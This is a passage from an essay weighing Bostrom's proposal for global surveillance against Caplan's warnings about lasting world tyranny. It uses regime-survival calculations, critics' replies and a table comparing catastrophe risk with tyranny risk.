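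If the yearly risk levels off, a few states can last a very long time, but surviving a thousand years is still unlikely. If the risk rose steadily from 0.2% to 1% over two centuries and then stayed there, about 30% of states would reach the age of 200, and only about one in 10,000 would reach 1,000. According to Washington State University, Chinese dynasties over the past two millennia lasted at most about 300 years.

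All these states had neighbours. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the farming states of the Old World and gives some idea of what happens without strong neighbours. In the simulation, 30% of states collapse from within and growing rivals annex the rest. The largest empires have few rivals able to invade them, but every one collapses from within, and they do not last correspondingly longer. This is only weak evidence about a world government, because the model has a built-in cause of collapse. Populations grow until there are too few elite positions to go round, which might not happen in a modern economy.

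### Why an average lifespan can mislead

Suppose a new world regime takes power, and observers give a 10% chance that its rulers truly cannot be removed. They give a 90% chance that it is an ordinary dictatorship with a 2% yearly chance of ending. The chance that it lasts 1,000 years is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.98^1000

The second term is less than two in a billion, so the answer is 10%.

Averaging the two cases before calculating survival gives a very different answer. The average yearly chance of ending is 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%, and a regime that faced a constant 1.8% would have about one chance in 77 million of lasting 1,000 years. Half of all regimes in the mixture would be gone after 40 years, only slightly later than if all of them were ordinary, so a historian who knew only the typical lifespan could easily miss the 10% that never end.

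The longer the regime survived, the more likely it would be that its rulers could not be removed, but this evidence would come too late to be much use in preventing the regime. The probability would rise from 10% at the start to 46% after 100 years and 86% after 200 years.

Caplan's 25% makes sense only if he had something like this mixture in mind. If regimes ended at the yearly rates in the historical record, a thousand-year tyranny would be almost impossible, even if a tyranny were certain to arise. Caplan argues that a world without foreign rivals could produce a new kind of regime. No regime in the historical record ruled the world, so the historical averages cannot refute his argument, but they also give no reason to prefer 25% to 2.5%.

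### Bostrom's two replies

Bostrom first replies to the danger of turnkey totalitarianism by arguing that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis. He expects that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if that prevented another attack. A surveillance system built in that mood would probably have few safeguards.

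He gives no numbers, but we can test the logic with invented ones. Suppose a careful system has a 2% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny and a crash programme has a 10% chance. If there is a 30% chance of a crisis that would trigger a crash programme, waiting carries a 3% risk of tyranny, so building the careful system now is safer. If the chance of a crisis is 10%, waiting carries a 1% risk and is safer.

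The reply also depends on the safeguards surviving the crisis. If a frightened government would remove them half the time, leaving a system as dangerous as the crash programme, the careful system's total risk in the first example would rise to about 3.2%, and building early would be slightly worse than waiting.

Bostrom also replies that even if the careful system did add to the risk of totalitarian rule, the added risk might be worth accepting for protection against weapons of mass destruction that anyone could make. This is reasonable in principle, but it requires estimates of both risks. His critics think he overstates what the system would prevent or understates the harm it would do.

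### Whether the remedy is worse

Caplan warns against treating problems as intolerable. He writes on Econlib that one of the main lessons of totalitarian history is that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich gradually, while some that declared total war on it starved their own people. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could become the reason for a world government, and that uniting against a threat might be more dangerous than the threat.

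Caplan's conclusion depends on his belief that the other threats are small. Of the dangers in the book that contained his chapter, only nuclear war made him hesitate. One reader replied on Econlib that death from advanced AI or nanotechnology seemed far more likely to him than death in a plane crash, and that the end of civilisation would also prevent a future that might last billions of years. Someone who agrees with that reader can accept everything Caplan says about totalitarianism and still want stronger controls.

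The investor Peter Thiel makes a similar argument in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk, and people would accept a one-world state because they feared the alternative. Thiel cited *One World or None*, a short American film from 1946 about the atomic bomb, whose title expresses the choice he thinks people should reject.

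The history of nuclear weapons since that film does not support Thiel's warning very well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured proposals of this kind. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Eighty years later nine states have nuclear weapons, and fear of catastrophe has so far produced treaties and inspectors rather than a world government. A home-made plague might frighten governments more, because no balance of power would deter the people making it. Thiel's career also complicates his warning, since he co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments combine and search their data.

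Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that Bostrom's system would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about preventing the worst catastrophes. A world state would have to stay in power to protect people from dangerous inventions, which would give it a reason to crush opposition. Tabarrok thinks at least 15% of people might resist such strict control, and killing all of them would count as devastation by Bostrom's own definition.

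The Khmer Rouge killed on that scale within its own borders, murdering about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, according to 80,000 Hours. But few dictatorships kill everyone who resents them, and the Chinese counties with the newest cameras recorded only a small rise in political detentions. Good surveillance may let a regime frighten most of its opponents without killing them.

Tabarrok's other objections are stronger. A world state would want powerful weapons to stop regions from breaking away, so it might research the inventions it was supposed to suppress. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons for this purpose. A world state might also fail to use its powers well. Many governments could end wasteful farm subsidies but keep paying them because the farmers who benefit are politically active. Similarly, even a world authority with complete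 information might not ban a dangerous technology that made an influential group rich.

### Looking into the urn first

Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. A car owner who knows nothing about engines might despair of finding a fault among thousands of parts, but a good mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and which tend to fail. He thinks researchers could similarly map possible technologies, showing which inventions depend on which others and where the dangerous ones probably lie. They could combine expert surveys, patent records and computer simulations, as one study of the aerospace industry did to compare forecasting methods.

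With such a map, governments could restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everyone. The map would also help them judge whether Bostrom's hypothesis was true before they built anything drastic. Ćirković concedes that the world might be unlucky enough to need the High-tech Panopticon anyway.

Technologies that nobody has foreseen are the hardest to map and may be the most dangerous. An accurate map would also help terrorists find dangerous technologies. If its makers kept it secret, the public could not check whether a restricted field was dangerous or only inconvenient for the government.

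### Building defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed "defensive accelerationism", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anybody more power over them. 80,000 Hours gives examples such as encryption, better cybersecurity, tools that identify misinformation, and protective equipment against disease.

Masks, clean air and vaccines do not have to prevent every infection to stop a plague, and nobody has to find the person who released the virus. An epidemic shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect five others, these measures have to prevent more than 80% of infections, or more than 90% if each would normally infect ten.

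Tabarrok goes further and argues that faster progress in general makes the world safer, because it brings the defence sooner. If an urn holds only two balls, a weapon and the defence against it, somebody who draws them one at a time has an even chance of drawing the weapon first, while somebody who draws both at once always has the defence. But a vaccine protects people only after they receive it, and vaccinating eight billion people takes time. If a weapon took a week to make and the defence took five years to distribute, discovering both on the same day would still leave people exposed for almost five years.

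There may be no affordable defence against some weapons, and Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear explosions. 80,000 Hours also warns that defensive tools can help the wrong people. Criminals use encryption, and a dictator could use good cybersecurity to stop other countries from disrupting a dangerous AI project.

Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In a January 2025 essay he suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort against dangerous AI, to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a renewal each week, and the signatures would apply to every chip at once. Because the bodies could not switch off a single dissident's computer, the system would be a poor tool of persecution, but a group that controlled all three could still threaten to halt everyone's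 work.

### A worked comparison

Whether a surveillance regime is worth its dangers depends on three quantities: how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe, how much it increases the chance of lasting tyranny, and how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. If k is the badness of the tyranny divided by the badness of the catastrophe, the net benefit is

catastrophe risk removed − k × tyranny risk added

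In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from misaligned AI. To match Caplan's thousand-year period, the table below applies these risks to each of ten centuries, though Ord does not expect them to stay constant. This gives a 29% chance of catastrophe from pandemics and 65% from AI.

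The table's figure for the risk of tyranny is the difference between Caplan's 25% for a world with one government and his 0.1% for a world that keeps its present number of countries. The one-point risk for laboratory controls and the reductions in catastrophe risk per century are invented. The first two columns of figures are in percentage points, and a positive number in any of the last three columns favours the system.

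| System | Catastrophe risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Net if k = 0.5 | Net if k = 1 | Net if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World authority that halves the pandemic risk | 13.3 | 24.9 | +0.8 | −11.6 | −36.5 |
| World authority that cuts the pandemic risk by 90% | 25.5 | 24.9 | +13.0 | +0.6 | −24.3 |
| World authority that cuts the AI risk by 90% | 55.6 | 24.9 | +43.1 | +30.7 | +5.8 |
| Laboratory controls that cut the pandemic risk by 10% | 2.5 | 1 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

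A world authority to prevent plagues could do more good than harm, more harm than good, or about as much of each, depending on how well it works and how bad tyranny would be. An authority to prevent an AI catastrophe would do more good than harm in all three columns, but only if it prevented 90% of the danger. It would not do so if its rulers exempted themselves from the ban.

People can reasonably disagree about k. 80,000 Hours says permanent totalitarian rule could be as bad as extinction or worse, which would make k at least 1. But a tyranny that fell after 1,000 years might leave people free to build a good future, so k could be well below 1 for the shorter regimes in Caplan's estimate.

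The comparison also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Bostrom's threshold of 15% deaths includes disasters from which civilisation could recover. If such a disaster were a tenth as bad as extinction, and the tyranny were as bad as extinction, k would be 10. The laboratory controls would then do more harm than good unless they reduced the risk of disaster by more than ten percentage points. But disasters of that size are more likely than extinction, so the controls might prevent more of them.

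Defensive technology changes the comparison even if it works only partly. Suppose better vaccines and air filters halve the pandemic risk before anyone builds a world authority. An authority that cut the remaining risk by 90% would then remove 13.8 points of pandemic risk instead of 25.5, while adding the same 24.9 points of tyranny risk. At k = 1, this would turn a marginal case for building the authority into a clear case against it.

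The tyranny figure has the least evidence and strongly affects the result. If a world authority added 2.5 points of risk instead of 24.9, every entry in the table would be positive.
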